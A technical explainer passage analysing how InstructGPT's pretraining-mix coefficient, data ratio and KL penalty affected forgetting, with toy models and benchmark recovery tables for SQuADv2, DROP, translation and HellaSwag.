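An invented minibatch shows how much this matters. Every response has 100 tokens, every pretraining passage has 2,000, and every response token has an advantage of 1. Each term's total is the sum of the weights that the program puts on the log-probabilities of individual tokens, and the ratio is the pretraining total divided by the PPO total. Averaging over examples comes first in every case, so the number of passages doesn't affect the ratio.

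| PPO term | Pretraining term | Pretraining weight relative to PPO, at γ = 27.8 | γ needed for a relative weight of 27.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| averaged over tokens | averaged over tokens | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| summed | summed | 556 | 1.39 |
| summed | averaged over tokens | 0.278 | 2,780 |
| averaged over tokens | summed | 55,600 | 0.0139 |

In the second row, each passage has 2,000 tokens with a weight of 27.8 each, for a total of 55,600, and each response has 100 tokens with a weight of 1, so the ratio is 556. If the program instead divided each response's sum by a fixed length of 1,000 and averaged the pretraining term, the ratio would be 278. The largest ratio in the table is 200,000 times the smallest, although every row uses the same published coefficient.

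The actual gradient sizes differ from these weights. The gradients of 2,000 tokens partly cancel, and they cancel more when the model already predicts the text well. Real advantages are both positive and negative, and most do not equal 1. But the ratio between rows does not depend on the gradients, as long as the lengths are the ones assumed here, so moving from one row to another would change γ's effect by that ratio.

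When OpenAI used more pretraining text and held γ constant, Ouyang and colleagues describe the benefit as a better estimate of the pretraining gradient. That makes sense only if the program averaged over passages. If it had summed them, doubling the number of passages would also have doubled the weight of the pretraining term. We can't tell from this how the program combined tokens within a passage. Averaging over tokens in both terms is common, so it is a reasonable guess, and it would make the first row of the table the right one.

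The formulas for Beaver do not help much. They average the PPO term over the tokens of a response, but they write the pretraining term as the probability of a whole answer and, as printed, omit its logarithm, presumably by mistake. Finding out what the program did requires reading the code. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) cites details like these as one reason outsiders have had trouble repeating OpenAI's work. It reproduces the earlier Reddit summarization results and lists more than 20 details relevant to the outcome.

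Song and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the mixture in tokens. Their program sums the weighted losses of all the tokens in a batch, from every source, and divides by the number of tokens that are not part of a prompt. They set the share of tokens from each source, and the program draws examples at a rate equal to that share divided by the source's average length. With passages of 2,000 tokens and responses of 100, an even split of tokens takes 20 responses for every passage. InstructGPT used eight passages for every response, which at those lengths would make pretraining text 99.4% of the tokens.

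## Choosing the coefficient and the amount of pretraining text

The pretraining term added two hyperparameters. The coefficient γ sets how strongly the term influences the model, and the data ratio sets how many pretraining passages each update uses to estimate its gradient. OpenAI chose both by experiment, mostly on the 1.3B model.

### The sweep over γ

Ouyang and colleagues trained 1.3B models with values of γ from about 1 to 100 on a logarithmic scale. They measured each model's F1 on SQuADv2 and DROP, and its validation reward, the average reward-model score on customer prompts kept out of training. They report that models trained with γ of 20 or more recovered the F1 that plain PPO had lost on both benchmarks, and that some tasks were more sensitive to γ than others.

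Validation reward fell as γ rose. Some drop is unavoidable because a model that must also predict web text has less freedom to maximize the reward model's score. OpenAI therefore looked for a value that restored the benchmark scores while barely lowering the reward, and chose 27.8. Labelers' ratings of single outputs on a 1-to-7 Likert scale hardly changed with γ.

The figure 27.8 looks oddly precise for a setting found this way. It may have been a point on a grid. Ten values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 100 begin 10, 12.9, 16.7, 21.5, 27.8. This is a guess, because Ouyang and colleagues do not list the values they tried. If the guess is right, 27.8 was the second grid value above 20, in the range that worked, and nobody had tuned it to three digits.

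OpenAI kept the coefficient at 27.8 for the 6B and 175B models, and Ouyang and colleagues write that this value "seems to work well across model sizes". They plot the sweep only for the 1.3B model. Repeating it with ten runs of the 175B model, at 60 petaflop/s-days each, would have taken 600 petaflop/s-days, about a sixth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

One value of γ plausibly suits all three model sizes because the effect of γ depends on the scale of the reward, and all three were trained against the same 6B reward model. A team with a different reward model can't assume the same value will work. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes pretraining gradients as having helped particular models in their own setups, and he warns against expecting such tools to work in every setup.

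### How much the 1.3B model recovered

The final 1.3B models allow a check on the word "recovered", because OpenAI tested them with and without worked examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark (F1) | Prompt | GPT-3 1.3B | Plain PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | few-shot | 58.86 | 48.11 | 58.33 | 95% |
| SQuADv2 | zero-shot | 51.97 | 45.37 | 45.46 | 1% |
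| DROP | few-shot | 25.43 | 21.61 | 23.89 | 60% |
| DROP | zero-shot | 17.68 | 14.70 | 14.71 | 0% |

With worked examples in the prompt, the pretraining term recovered nearly all of the performance lost on SQuADv2 and over half of that lost on DROP. Without them, it recovered almost nothing on either test. Ouyang and colleagues do not specify which kind of prompt they used in the sweep, but it was probably few-shot, because a zero-shot sweep would be unlikely to have shown a recovery at a coefficient of 27.8 when the final model shows almost none.

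The split may arise because pretraining text is full of patterns that continue, such as lists, tables and runs of questions with answers. The pretraining term trains the model to continue such patterns, and a few-shot prompt is one of them. A zero-shot prompt gives the model little to imitate, so it answers in the style it learned from the reward model. This would fit with the term preserving GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from examples more than its zero-shot behavior. No experiment in the paper tests this explanation.

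### Tuning and testing on the same two benchmarks

OpenAI first noticed the regressions on SQuADv2 and DROP, then used the same two tests to choose γ and reported the scores on them as evidence that the remedy works. Scores used to choose a setting tend to overstate how well it works, because a setting that scored well by chance is more likely to be chosen.

Choosing the best-scoring setting tends to overstate its performance, by an amount that can be estimated from the size of the benchmark. SQuADv2 has 11,873 questions, each scored between 0 and 1, so the standard error of a model's average is at most about 0.46 points on the 100-point scale. If ten settings were equally good, the one that scored best by chance would look about 1.5 standard errors, or 0.7 points, better than it was. This is probably an overestimate, because every setting is tested on the same questions and so shares much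 of the same random error. OpenAI also chose a compromise between benchmark scores and validation reward, from a range in which every value worked, rather than the setting with the top benchmark score.

So lucky selection can account for very little of a ten-point gain on SQuADv2, but it is a more serious concern for the DROP gain at 1.3B, which is only 2.3 points. Results also vary by chance between training runs, in addition to the variation from which questions are sampled, and Ouyang and colleagues mention repeating PPO runs with several random seeds only in their experiment on longer training.

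The larger models provide a partial check on the coefficient, since the published sweep did not include them. On few-shot SQuADv2, PPO-ptx scored within 1.5 points of GPT-3 at all three sizes. But OpenAI presumably looked at the larger models' scores before concluding that a coefficient of 27.8 worked for them, so the check is not fully independent.

OpenAI built its reward model from a 6B GPT-3 that it had already fine-tuned on nine public datasets, including DROP and QuAC, mostly for historical reasons. Ouyang and colleagues found similar results when they started the reward model from GPT-3 or the SFT model instead. Plain PPO and PPO-ptx trained against the same reward model, so the earlier fine-tuning can't explain the gap between them.

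Reusing the two benchmarks is a bigger problem for the broader claim that a γ of 27.8 protects all of GPT-3's other abilities. OpenAI tuned the coefficient on two English reading-comprehension tests. Its own sweep showed that tasks differ in how much pretraining weight they need, so a value that restores performance on SQuADv2 may be too small to protect a skill that nobody measured.

### The strength of the pull and the noise in it

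The data ratio controls how many passages the program averages to estimate the pull of the pretraining text, and γ multiplies that average. Doubling γ therefore doubles both the pull and its random error. Doubling the number of passages leaves the average pull unchanged and reduces the random error by a factor of √2, or about 1.41.

A model with a single parameter θ shows what each number does. Suppose that the pretraining loss is θ²/2, so the model predicts text best at θ = 0, and that PPO pushes θ away from 0 with a constant force *f*. Training uses plain gradient descent with a small learning rate η. Each update averages *n* passages, and the gradient from one passage has a random error with variance σ². Ignoring the noise in PPO's own gradient, the parameter ends up hovering around *f*/γ, and the average pretraining loss settles at about:

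extra loss ≈ *f*² / (2γ²) + ηγσ² / (4*n*)

The first part comes from PPO's push, and the second comes from noise. Doubling γ cuts the first part to a quarter but doubles the second. Doubling *n* halves the second part and doesn't change the first. These proportions do not carry over to InstructGPT, which has billions of parameters and uses an optimizer, Adam, that rescales every step. But the sketch explains how a model can get worse at predicting its pretraining text even while it is training on that text with a large enough coefficient.

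OpenAI saw this happen. Ouyang and colleagues held γ constant and varied the data ratio:

| Data ratio | Passages per update | Passages in a full run | Noise relative to a ratio of 8 | Training time relative to plain PPO | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 1,024,000 | 1.41 | about 1.5 | Pretraining loss often rose during training |
| 8 | 512 | 2,048,000 | 1 | 2 | OpenAI's choice |
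| 32 | 2,048 | 8,192,000 | 0.5 | about 5 | Better Likert scores in preliminary experiments |

Only the doubling of training time at a ratio of 8 is published. The other two times are estimates that assume each passage takes the same time to process, so a ratio of 8 adds the time of one plain PPO run and a ratio of 32 adds the time of four. The estimate for 32 agrees with the published remark that this ratio lengthens training "by a few fold".

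The result at 32 is curious because labelers' ratings hardly changed with γ. The optimizer acts on the sum of the two gradients, so random error in the pretraining gradient, multiplied by 27.8, also disturbs the part of the step meant to raise the reward. Less noisy pretraining gradients could then improve responses as well as text prediction. This is only a possible reading, since the experiments were preliminary and Ouyang and colleagues publish no scores from them.

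OpenAI kept the ratio at 8 to save time, so it trained the final models with less pretraining text than its early evidence suggested was best for ratings. The paper gives no benchmark results for other ratios, so the ratio's effect on SQuADv2 and DROP scores is unknown.

### What the extra text cost to train on

At 175B, supervised fine-tuning and the PPO-ptx run together took 1.8% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to pretrain GPT-3, which matches OpenAI's statement that its procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data. The 1.8% covers a single run of each and excludes the compute for the sweeps and for training the reward model.

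Ouyang and colleagues do not break down the 60 petaflop/s-days of the PPO-ptx run, but the pretraining text's share can be roughly estimated. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for every token, or about 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token for 175 billion parameters. If each of the 2,048,000 pretraining passages filled the model's window of about 2,000 tokens, they would have needed about 50 petaflop/s-days, or five-sixths of the run.

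The same rule partly supports the assumption about length. Supervised fine-tuning went through 12,725 examples 16 times. If every example is counted at the full 2,000 tokens, the rule gives the published figure of 4.9 petaflop/s-days, although the average example was far shorter. Programs often pad short examples to a fixed length, and OpenAI may have counted the padding. Pretraining passages need no padding, because a program can cut them to full length from long documents.

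If the estimate is right, the pretraining text accounted for most of the arithmetic in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning but only doubled the time it took. This is possible because PPO generates responses one token at a time, which leaves much of the hardware idle, whereas the model can process a whole pretraining passage at once. Ouyang and colleagues do not give the model size at which they measured the doubling. For the 1.3B model, the 6B reward model and 6B value function would have accounted for much of the time with or without the pretraining text.

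At a ratio of 32, the 175B run would have needed about 210 petaflop/s-days by this estimate, or nearly 6% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. That is a small share, but it would have made each experiment several times slower, and OpenAI was running many of them.

### Settings that interact with the pretraining term

Four other choices affect how much the model forgets or how well the term works:

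| Setting | Values tried | Model size | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text in the starting model's data | 0%, 10%, 50% | not stated | 10% |
| Episodes | 256,000 and 512,000 | 1.3B | 256,000 |
| Batch size, in episodes | 64 to 1,024 | 1.3B | 512 |
| Minibatch size, in episodes | 8 to 64 | 1.3B | 64 |

OpenAI tested several ways to fine-tune the model from which PPO starts. It compared one and two passes over the demonstrations, with pretraining text making up 0%, 10% or 50% of the mix, and asked labelers to rate the models after PPO. Only the 10% mix stood out. OpenAI used it with two passes, although Ouyang and colleagues report that PPO's results did not seem sensitive to these choices. The published chart appears to lack this combination, since its only bar marked as two passes has no pretraining text.

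OpenAI chose the learning rate for this stage by looking for a low loss on both held-out demonstrations and held-out pretraining text. It tried five rates for the two smaller models and three for 175B. For the SFT baseline, it instead kept the version with the best reward-model score and did not check how well that version still predicted web text. This fits with the baseline's large drops in benchmark performance.

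The evidence for the 10% mix remains thin. In an informal Hugging Face post, BramVanroy asked whether anyone had run later ablations of it. A respondent knew of no public ones and suspected that the mix had become less important for chat models, whose developers care more about human ratings than academic benchmarks. But the one available result, from OpenAI's own test, casts some doubt on this suspicion, because 10% stood out in human ratings.

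How much performance a model recovers depends on the length of training as well as on γ. Over 512,000 episodes of training with the usual γ of 27.8 and three random seeds, the 1.3B model's DROP and SQuADv2 scores fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below. The pretraining term slowed this decline but didn't stop it, so a developer who uses the same γ and trains for much longer should not expect the published scores.

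Ouyang and colleagues found no benefit from training for more than 256,000 episodes at this model size, but they leave open whether more distinct prompts or a larger model would change the result. At 512,000 episodes, each of the 31,144 customer prompts would be used about 16 times.

Human evaluations favored batches of 512 episodes. Minibatches of 32 did slightly better than minibatches of 64, but OpenAI used 64 because it kept the GPUs busier. At a fixed data ratio of 8, a minibatch of 32 comes with 256 pretraining passages instead of 512, so each pretraining gradient is as noisy as it would be at a ratio of 4 with the larger minibatch. Training also takes twice as many steps. Changing the minibatch size alone therefore changes how well the pretraining text keeps the model from drifting, so a description of the setup needs to include the minibatch size as well as the data ratio.

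For the 1.3B and 6B models, OpenAI scanned learning rates from 2.55 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 2.55 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, with and without the pretraining text. Without it, every plain PPO run above 8.05 × 10<sup>−6</sup> diverged, meaning that training broke down because the steps were too large. PPO-ptx appeared less sensitive to the learning rate. The published rates fit a scan of seven values evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, in which case plain PPO failed at the top three.

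The pretraining term could stabilize training in two ways. It pulls the model back when a large step makes it worse at ordinary text, as usually happens when a run becomes unstable. It also adds to the gradients that Adam uses to scale its steps, which shrinks the part of each step that comes from PPO and so acts like a lower learning rate for the reward. If this second effect were all the term did, gentler PPO would preserve the benchmark scores equally well, but a much heavier KL penalty, which also restrains PPO, did not.

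Lower sensitivity to the learning rate is most useful at 175B, where OpenAI could try only two rates, 2.55 × 10<sup>−6</sup> and 3.74 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. Ouyang and colleagues do not list the learning rates behind the final models, so the plain PPO and PPO-ptx models in the results may differ in learning rate as well as in γ, which complicates the comparison between them.

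## Testing a stronger KL penalty instead

InstructGPT's training already included a KL penalty that keeps the model near a reference model, so OpenAI could try the simpler remedy of raising the penalty's weight, β. This requires no pretraining text, so developers without access to their base model's pretraining data could use it too. It also adds no training time, because training already compares every response with the reference model, whereas mixing in pretraining text doubled the time.

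### The sweep over β

Ouyang and colleagues tested a stronger KL penalty on the 1.3B model. They set γ to 0 and trained models at values of β spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale up to 2.0, which is 100 times the usual 0.02. As in the sweep over γ, they measured the validation reward and F1 on DROP and SQuADv2.

The KL penalty normally compares the model in training with the lightly tuned model that PPO starts from. In this sweep, they also replaced that reference model with GPT-3, the natural model to pull toward if the aim is to recover GPT-3's scores.

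The scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, even at a β of 2.0, and the validation reward dropped sharply when β was too large. The sweep over γ, at the same model size, had found a value that restored both scores with little loss of reward. OpenAI got similar results with either reference model, so the choice of GPT-3 does not explain why the scores failed to recover. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data distribution is critical for fixing the regressions. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, later saw much the same pattern when they added a reverse-KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning.

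A β of 2.0 is a severe setting. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the optimal policy (the reference model's probabilities times *e* to the power of reward over β) as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The larger β is, the less the evidence counts:

| Quantity | β = 0.02 | β = 2.0 |
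|---|---|---|
| Deduction for a 100-token response whose tokens are each twice as likely as under the reference | 1.4 | 139 |
| Factor by which a reward lead of 1 multiplies a response's odds against another response | about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1.65 |
| Reward lead that makes up for being a million times less likely under the reference | 0.28 | 27.6 |

GPT-3 can be far less likely to answer a request directly than to continue it with a list of further requests. At the usual β, a small lead in reward is enough to make the answer more probable than the list. At a β of 2.0, an answer that starts out a million times less likely would need a reward lead of 27.6, although labelers usually prefer a response with a lead of 1. The optimal model at 2.0 therefore responds to customer prompts much as GPT-3 does, so its validation reward is low.

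The low benchmark scores are harder to explain. When PPO starts from its reference model, the KL penalty is initially zero. The trained model beats its starting point on the objective only if its gain in reward is larger than β times its divergence from the reference. At a β of 2.0, a reward gain of 3 can offset a divergence of at most 1.5 over a whole response, or 0.015 per token if the response has 100 tokens. A model that has moved so little should read passages about as well as it did at the start. The 1.3B starting model was apparently no worse than GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2, since both scores began above GPT-3's in the experiment with longer training.

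### Text that the penalty does not cover

Ouyang and colleagues stop at their conclusion about the pretraining data. The explanation below goes further than their paper, which does not test it.

The KL penalty covers only responses to customer prompts, so an update that leaves those responses unchanged incurs no penalty, however much it harms the model on other prompts. Multiplying β by 100 makes no difference, because the divergence on customer prompts is still zero.

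The pretraining passages are not benchmark questions either, but they include many kinds of writing that customers seldom put in a prompt.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make a similar argument about models that learn several tasks in turn. They prove a limit on how much a model's average score on an earlier task can change while it trains on a new one:

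change in score ≤ *B* √(*H* × *D* / 2)

*B* is the range of possible scores, *H* is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and *D* is the average divergence per token between the old model and the new one, measured on the old model's answers to the earlier task's prompts. With scores between 0 and 1, answers of at most 10 tokens and a *D* of 0.01, the score can change by at most about 0.22. The limit is loose, since a model can drift a long way without getting worse. But if DROP is the earlier task, a penalty on customer prompts limits *D* only to the extent that the two kinds of text resemble each other.

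The direction of the divergence also matters. *D* is a forward KL, like the one the pretraining term minimizes, but the penalty is a reverse KL, which levels off when a model stops producing something. In the "sofa" example it levelled off at 0.29, so the deduction would be at most 0.006 at a β of 0.02 and 0.58 at a β of 2.0.

### A toy case with two contexts

A model with two parameters, *a* and *s*, shows how a stronger KL penalty can fail where a training term on other text succeeds. All the numbers are invented.

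Context A is a customer's prompt, to which the model gives either a good or a bad response. The logit (log-odds) of the good response is *a* + *s*. Context B is a benchmark passage with a right and a wrong answer, and the logit of the right answer is 2.2 − *s*. Changing *a* affects only A, while raising *s* helps in A and hurts in B. Both parameters start at 0, so the model gives the good response in A with probability 0.50 and the right answer in B with probability 0.90.

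Training on the reward, with the usual KL penalty, pushes A's logit to 2. The two parameters have the same effect on A, so they take equal steps and stop at *a* = *s* = 1. At that point, B's logit has fallen to 1.2, which lowers the probability of the right answer on B to 0.77. The training signal comes entirely from A, so it doesn't reflect this drop.

The optimal logit differs from the reference model's by the reward lead divided by β, so strengthening the KL penalty on A by doubling β cuts A's logit from 2 to 1. Training then stops at *a* = *s* = 0.5. B's probability recovers to 0.85, but the gain in A halves. The harm and the gain shrink together because the penalty limits *a*, which does no harm to B, as much as it limits *s*.

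A term that rewards the model for predicting B correctly acts on *s* alone. Whenever *s* rises, this term pushes it back toward 0. A's logit then falls short of 2, the reward pushes both parameters up again, and *a* gradually takes over the whole gain. Training settles at *a* = 2 and *s* = 0, which satisfies both terms:

| Training | *a* | *s* | Good response in A | Right answer in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
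| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Reward with the usual penalty | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Penalty doubled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Penalty 100 times as strong | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.90 |
| Usual penalty and a term on B | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Drift that leaves A unchanged | −1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found a similar pattern for reward. It trained 1.2B models in the InstructGPT setting, with a "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. At every strength of the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the score level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have done. The paper notes that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. It did not measure benchmark scores, but if those also depend mainly on distance, raising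 β would only have the same effect as stopping training earlier.

The toy's one difference from OpenAI's result is that B recovers almost completely when the penalty is 100 times as strong, though nearly all the gain in A is lost. OpenAI lost much of the reward and still did not get the benchmark scores back.

The last row of the table suggests why. If *a* falls by 1 while *s* rises by 1, A's logit stays at 0 and the KL penalty on A is zero, yet B does as badly as after ordinary reward training. Training on A alone never makes this move in the toy model, because it always changes the two parameters equally. In a real run, each gradient comes from 64 sampled responses, so it contains random errors that push the parameters in many directions. Adam also scales its steps to the recent size of the gradients, so a penalty 100 times as strong does not make the steps 100 times smaller. The penalty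 would then correct only the drift that changes the responses to customer prompts, and the rest could build up over 4,000 updates. This is a conjecture about InstructGPT, which OpenAI could have checked by measuring the divergence from GPT-3 on pretraining text at each value of β.

*RL's Razor* (2025) found that divergence measured on the new task reliably predicted how much a model forgot elsewhere. This is compatible with this reasoning, because in the toy, too, B loses more the further A moves, as long as *a* and *s* move together. A term on B breaks that link, so a good predictor of forgetting under ordinary training can still be a poor means of preventing it.

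The toy is much simpler than a real model, which has billions of parameters. In a real model, a change that helps with customer prompts can also help on a benchmark, as plain PPO's gains on RTE suggest. Some customer prompts also resemble benchmark questions, so the real penalty gives reading comprehension a little protection. The toy applies the protective term directly to B, whereas OpenAI's term acted on GPT-3's training text and could protect SQuADv2 only to the extent that predicting that text uses the same skills. The two goals are also fully compatible in the toy, but in OpenAI's sweep the validation reward fell as γ rose.

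OpenAI's comparison does not show which feature of the pretraining term made it work. The term differs from the KL penalty in the text it uses, in the direction of the divergence, and in its target, which is the text itself and not a frozen model. Applying the ordinary KL penalty to a much broader set of prompts would have separated the effect of the text from the other two differences, but Ouyang and colleagues do not report such an experiment. The text may not have to be the original pretraining data, since *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) uses passages that the original model generates without a prompt.

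### The penalty was still needed with the mix

Even with the pretraining text mixed in, labelers' Likert scores were best at a KL coefficient (β) of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

The poor result with a KL coefficient of 0 fits the toy case. The term on B depends only on *s*, so it doesn't limit how far *a* can push A's logit. If the reward model overrates some kind of response, the pretraining text doesn't stop the model from producing it more and more often, as long as the model still predicts web pages well. Korbak and colleagues point out that even with a perfect reward model, the optimal policy without a KL penalty gives all its probability to the highest-scoring response, so the model loses its variety.

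At a β of 2, the KL penalty is probably so strong that the model learns little from the reward, and labelers see responses close to those of the starting model. The pretraining term cannot help with that.

The Likert scores depended clearly on β but hardly changed with γ. The benchmark scores recovered as γ increased but not as β increased. The two coefficients mostly control different things, so a developer can't expect to fix a badly chosen value of one by adjusting the other.

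*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* raises doubt about whether the KL penalty is necessary. The researchers set it to 0 in all their reinforcement learning runs except those testing the penalty, because with it the reward model's score rose further above the gold score. But they could measure the gold score throughout training and see where it peaked. InstructGPT's runs had a fixed length of 256,000 episodes, and only human ratings could show that a model had passed its best point. In such a run, a small penalty may substitute for stopping in time.

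## What the final models recovered on SQuAD, DROP, HellaSwag and translation

The final InstructGPT models combined the usual KL penalty with a pretraining coefficient of 27.8. Ouyang and colleagues publish the models' benchmark scores but not the share of plain PPO's loss that each one recovered. The shares below are calculated from those scores by dividing the gain from plain PPO to PPO-ptx by the fall from GPT-3 to plain PPO. On zero-shot translation at 175B, for example, plain PPO fell 14.76 BLEU points below GPT-3 and PPO-ptx recovered 10.12 of them, or 69%. A share above 100% means that PPO-ptx beat GPT-3.

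### Scores at 175B

| Benchmark | Prompt | GPT-3 | Plain PPO | PPO-ptx | Share regained (calculated) | PPO-ptx minus GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 101% | +0.18 |
| | zero-shot | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 | 78% | −4.45 |
| DROP (F1) | few-shot | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% | −1.93 |
| | zero-shot | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 15% | −12.30 |
| French to English (BLEU) | few-shot | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% | −3.17 |
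| | zero-shot | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 | 69% | −4.64 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | few-shot | 0.791 | 0.759 | 0.820 | 191% | +0.029 |
| | zero-shot | 0.781 | 0.743 | 0.807 | 168% | +0.026 |

PPO-ptx fully recovers GPT-3's performance on few-shot SQuADv2. It scores 0.18 points higher, but that difference is smaller than the test's sampling error.

PPO-ptx recovered the least on zero-shot DROP, where it regained about a seventh of the points PPO had lost and ended 12 points below GPT-3. Its score of 15.23 is lower than the 17.68 of the smallest GPT-3, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters.

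Translation and HellaSwag are better evidence for the method than the two reading tests, because OpenAI chose γ using SQuADv2 and DROP, and nothing published suggests that it tuned on the other two. The pretraining term recovered about 70% to 75% of a large loss on translation and more than reversed a small loss on HellaSwag, so the benefit extends beyond the tests used for tuning. The remaining translation gap of 3 to 5 BLEU points has no error bars because the scoring software did not report any.

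Ouyang and colleagues write that, in the few-shot results, the pretraining updates mitigate the regressions "on all datasets", and that the resulting model surpasses GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lags behind it on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation. The results on the eight language tests covered here support the first claim well. With worked examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx scored above plain PPO at all three model sizes wherever plain PPO scored below GPT-3. The same was true at 175B without examples, although the gain on zero-shot DROP was small enough that "mitigate" overstates it.

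The second part understates the results on SQuADv2. The 175B model trails GPT-3 there only in the zero-shot setting, and the 6B model beats GPT-3 by 1.45 points few-shot.

OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of the models is more optimistic than the paper. It describes the mix as "in several cases even surpassing the GPT‑3 baseline". At 175B, PPO-ptx did score higher than GPT-3 in 7 of the 16 combinations of test and prompt, but plain PPO was already ahead in three of those, so the pretraining term accounts for the other four: both HellaSwag scores, few-shot SQuADv2 (narrowly) and few-shot QuAC. The announcement also claims that OpenAI does not have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities as measured by academic tests. The translation and zero-shot DROP results contradict this.

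The 175B SFT model is another useful comparison, because a developer could stop at supervised fine-tuning. PPO-ptx beats it on SQuADv2 and HellaSwag in both the zero-shot and few-shot settings. On translation, PPO-ptx is 1.7 points ahead few-shot and 2.6 points behind zero-shot. The SFT model is slightly ahead on DROP in both settings. Overall, PPO-ptx therefore lost no more performance on these tests than the SFT baseline did from its 16 passes over the demonstrations. That is a weak standard, because the baseline's fine-tuning included no pretraining text.

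### The smaller models

The share regained at each size shows a split between the two kinds of prompt:

| Benchmark | Prompt | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | few-shot | 95% | 115% | 101% |
| | zero-shot | 1% | −2% | 78% |
| DROP | few-shot | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| | zero-shot | 0% | −22% | 15% |
| French to English | few-shot | 62% | 65% | 76% |
| | zero-shot | 55% | 53% | 69% |

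HellaSwag is missing from this table because plain PPO lost so little on it at the smaller model sizes (0.006 at 6B, few-shot) that the percentage recovered would mean little.

With worked examples, the recovery looks much the same at every model size, but without them it depends on the test. Translation regained over half its loss at all three sizes, while zero-shot SQuADv2 regained nothing at 1.3B and 6B. The 6B model scored 47.42 on SQuADv2 after plain PPO and 47.23 after PPO-ptx, against 58.66 for GPT-3. The PPO and PPO-ptx scores are both below the 50 points that a program would get by abstaining on every question.

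Zero-shot DROP at 6B is the one clear case where PPO-ptx scored lower than plain PPO. Plain PPO had already fallen from 19.96 to 12.34, and PPO-ptx fell further, to 10.64. With 9,536 questions, the 1.7-point difference is too large to come from the choice of test questions. It could still come from variation between training runs, since there is only one run of each kind at this size.

The pretraining term also repaired most of the damage to the advantage of size. Plain PPO had left the 6B and 175B models level on few-shot SQuADv2 and had made the larger one the worse translator. After PPO-ptx the few-shot scores rise with size on all four tests:

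| Few-shot score after PPO-ptx | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 58.33 | 63.78 | 69.93 |
| DROP | 23.89 | 29.39 | 33.34 |
| French to English | 27.67 | 33.56 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag | 0.559 | 0.694 | 0.820 |

Zero-shot DROP is again the exception. GPT-3 improves by almost 10 points between 1.3B and 175B, while PPO-ptx improves by half a point, so its gap behind GPT-3 widens with model size, from 3 points to 9 and then 12.

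### Why worked examples make such a difference

Ouyang and colleagues do not explain why few-shot scores recovered so much more than zero-shot ones. The explanations below are hypotheses, and OpenAI published no experiment testing them.

The simplest explanation is wordiness, which was already suspected in plain PPO's answers. InstructGPT may answer in full sentences unless the prompt shows it that a few words will do. Extra words lower F1 most when the right answer is short. If the target is a single number and the model puts it in a ten-word sentence, F1 is 0.18. Most of DROP's answers are numbers, so wordiness should lower scores more on DROP than on almost any other test.

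*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) gives an idea of how much wording can lower F1 scores. The researchers gave four instruction-following models questions and passages but no worked examples. One was a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI describes as a sibling of InstructGPT. Human annotators judged 961 of 1,200 answers correct, and those 961 had an average F1 of 0.45 and a median of 0.33. When a correct answer scored very low, the most common reason was that the model had elaborated. These were different models and questions, so the 0.45 does not transfer to InstructGPT's scores on DROP, but it makes a 12-point loss from wording alone believable.

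The prompts fit this account in one respect. Even zero-shot SQuADv2 prompts could include answered questions, which show the model what an answer should look like, while the zero-shot DROP prompt contained only an instruction, one passage and one question. At 175B, PPO-ptx recovered 78% of the lost performance on zero-shot SQuADv2 and 15% on zero-shot DROP. Translation from French to English doesn't need examples to show the form of the answer, and the shares recovered with and without them are close.

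But the smaller models had the same answered questions in their SQuADv2 prompts and regained nothing. Perhaps a larger model needs fewer examples to learn the pattern. Wordiness also cannot be the full explanation, because plain PPO had presumably learned to be wordy from the same reward model, and worked examples helped it much less.

The number of points each model gains when the prompt includes worked examples shows this:

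| Gain in F1 from worked examples | GPT-3 | Plain PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, 1.3B | 6.89 | 2.74 | 12.87 |
| SQuADv2, 6B | 3.67 | 4.92 | 16.55 |
| SQuADv2, 175B | 5.45 | 8.27 | 10.08 |
| DROP, 1.3B | 7.75 | 6.91 | 9.18 |
| DROP, 6B | 10.12 | 14.77 | 18.75 |
| DROP, 175B | 7.74 | 14.70 | 18.11 |

PPO-ptx gains the most from few-shot examples in every row. A model with a low zero-shot score has more room to gain, which explains part of the difference from GPT-3. It doesn't explain the difference from plain PPO on SQuADv2 at the two smaller sizes, where the two models' zero-shot scores are within 0.2 points of each other but only PPO-ptx gains much from the examples.

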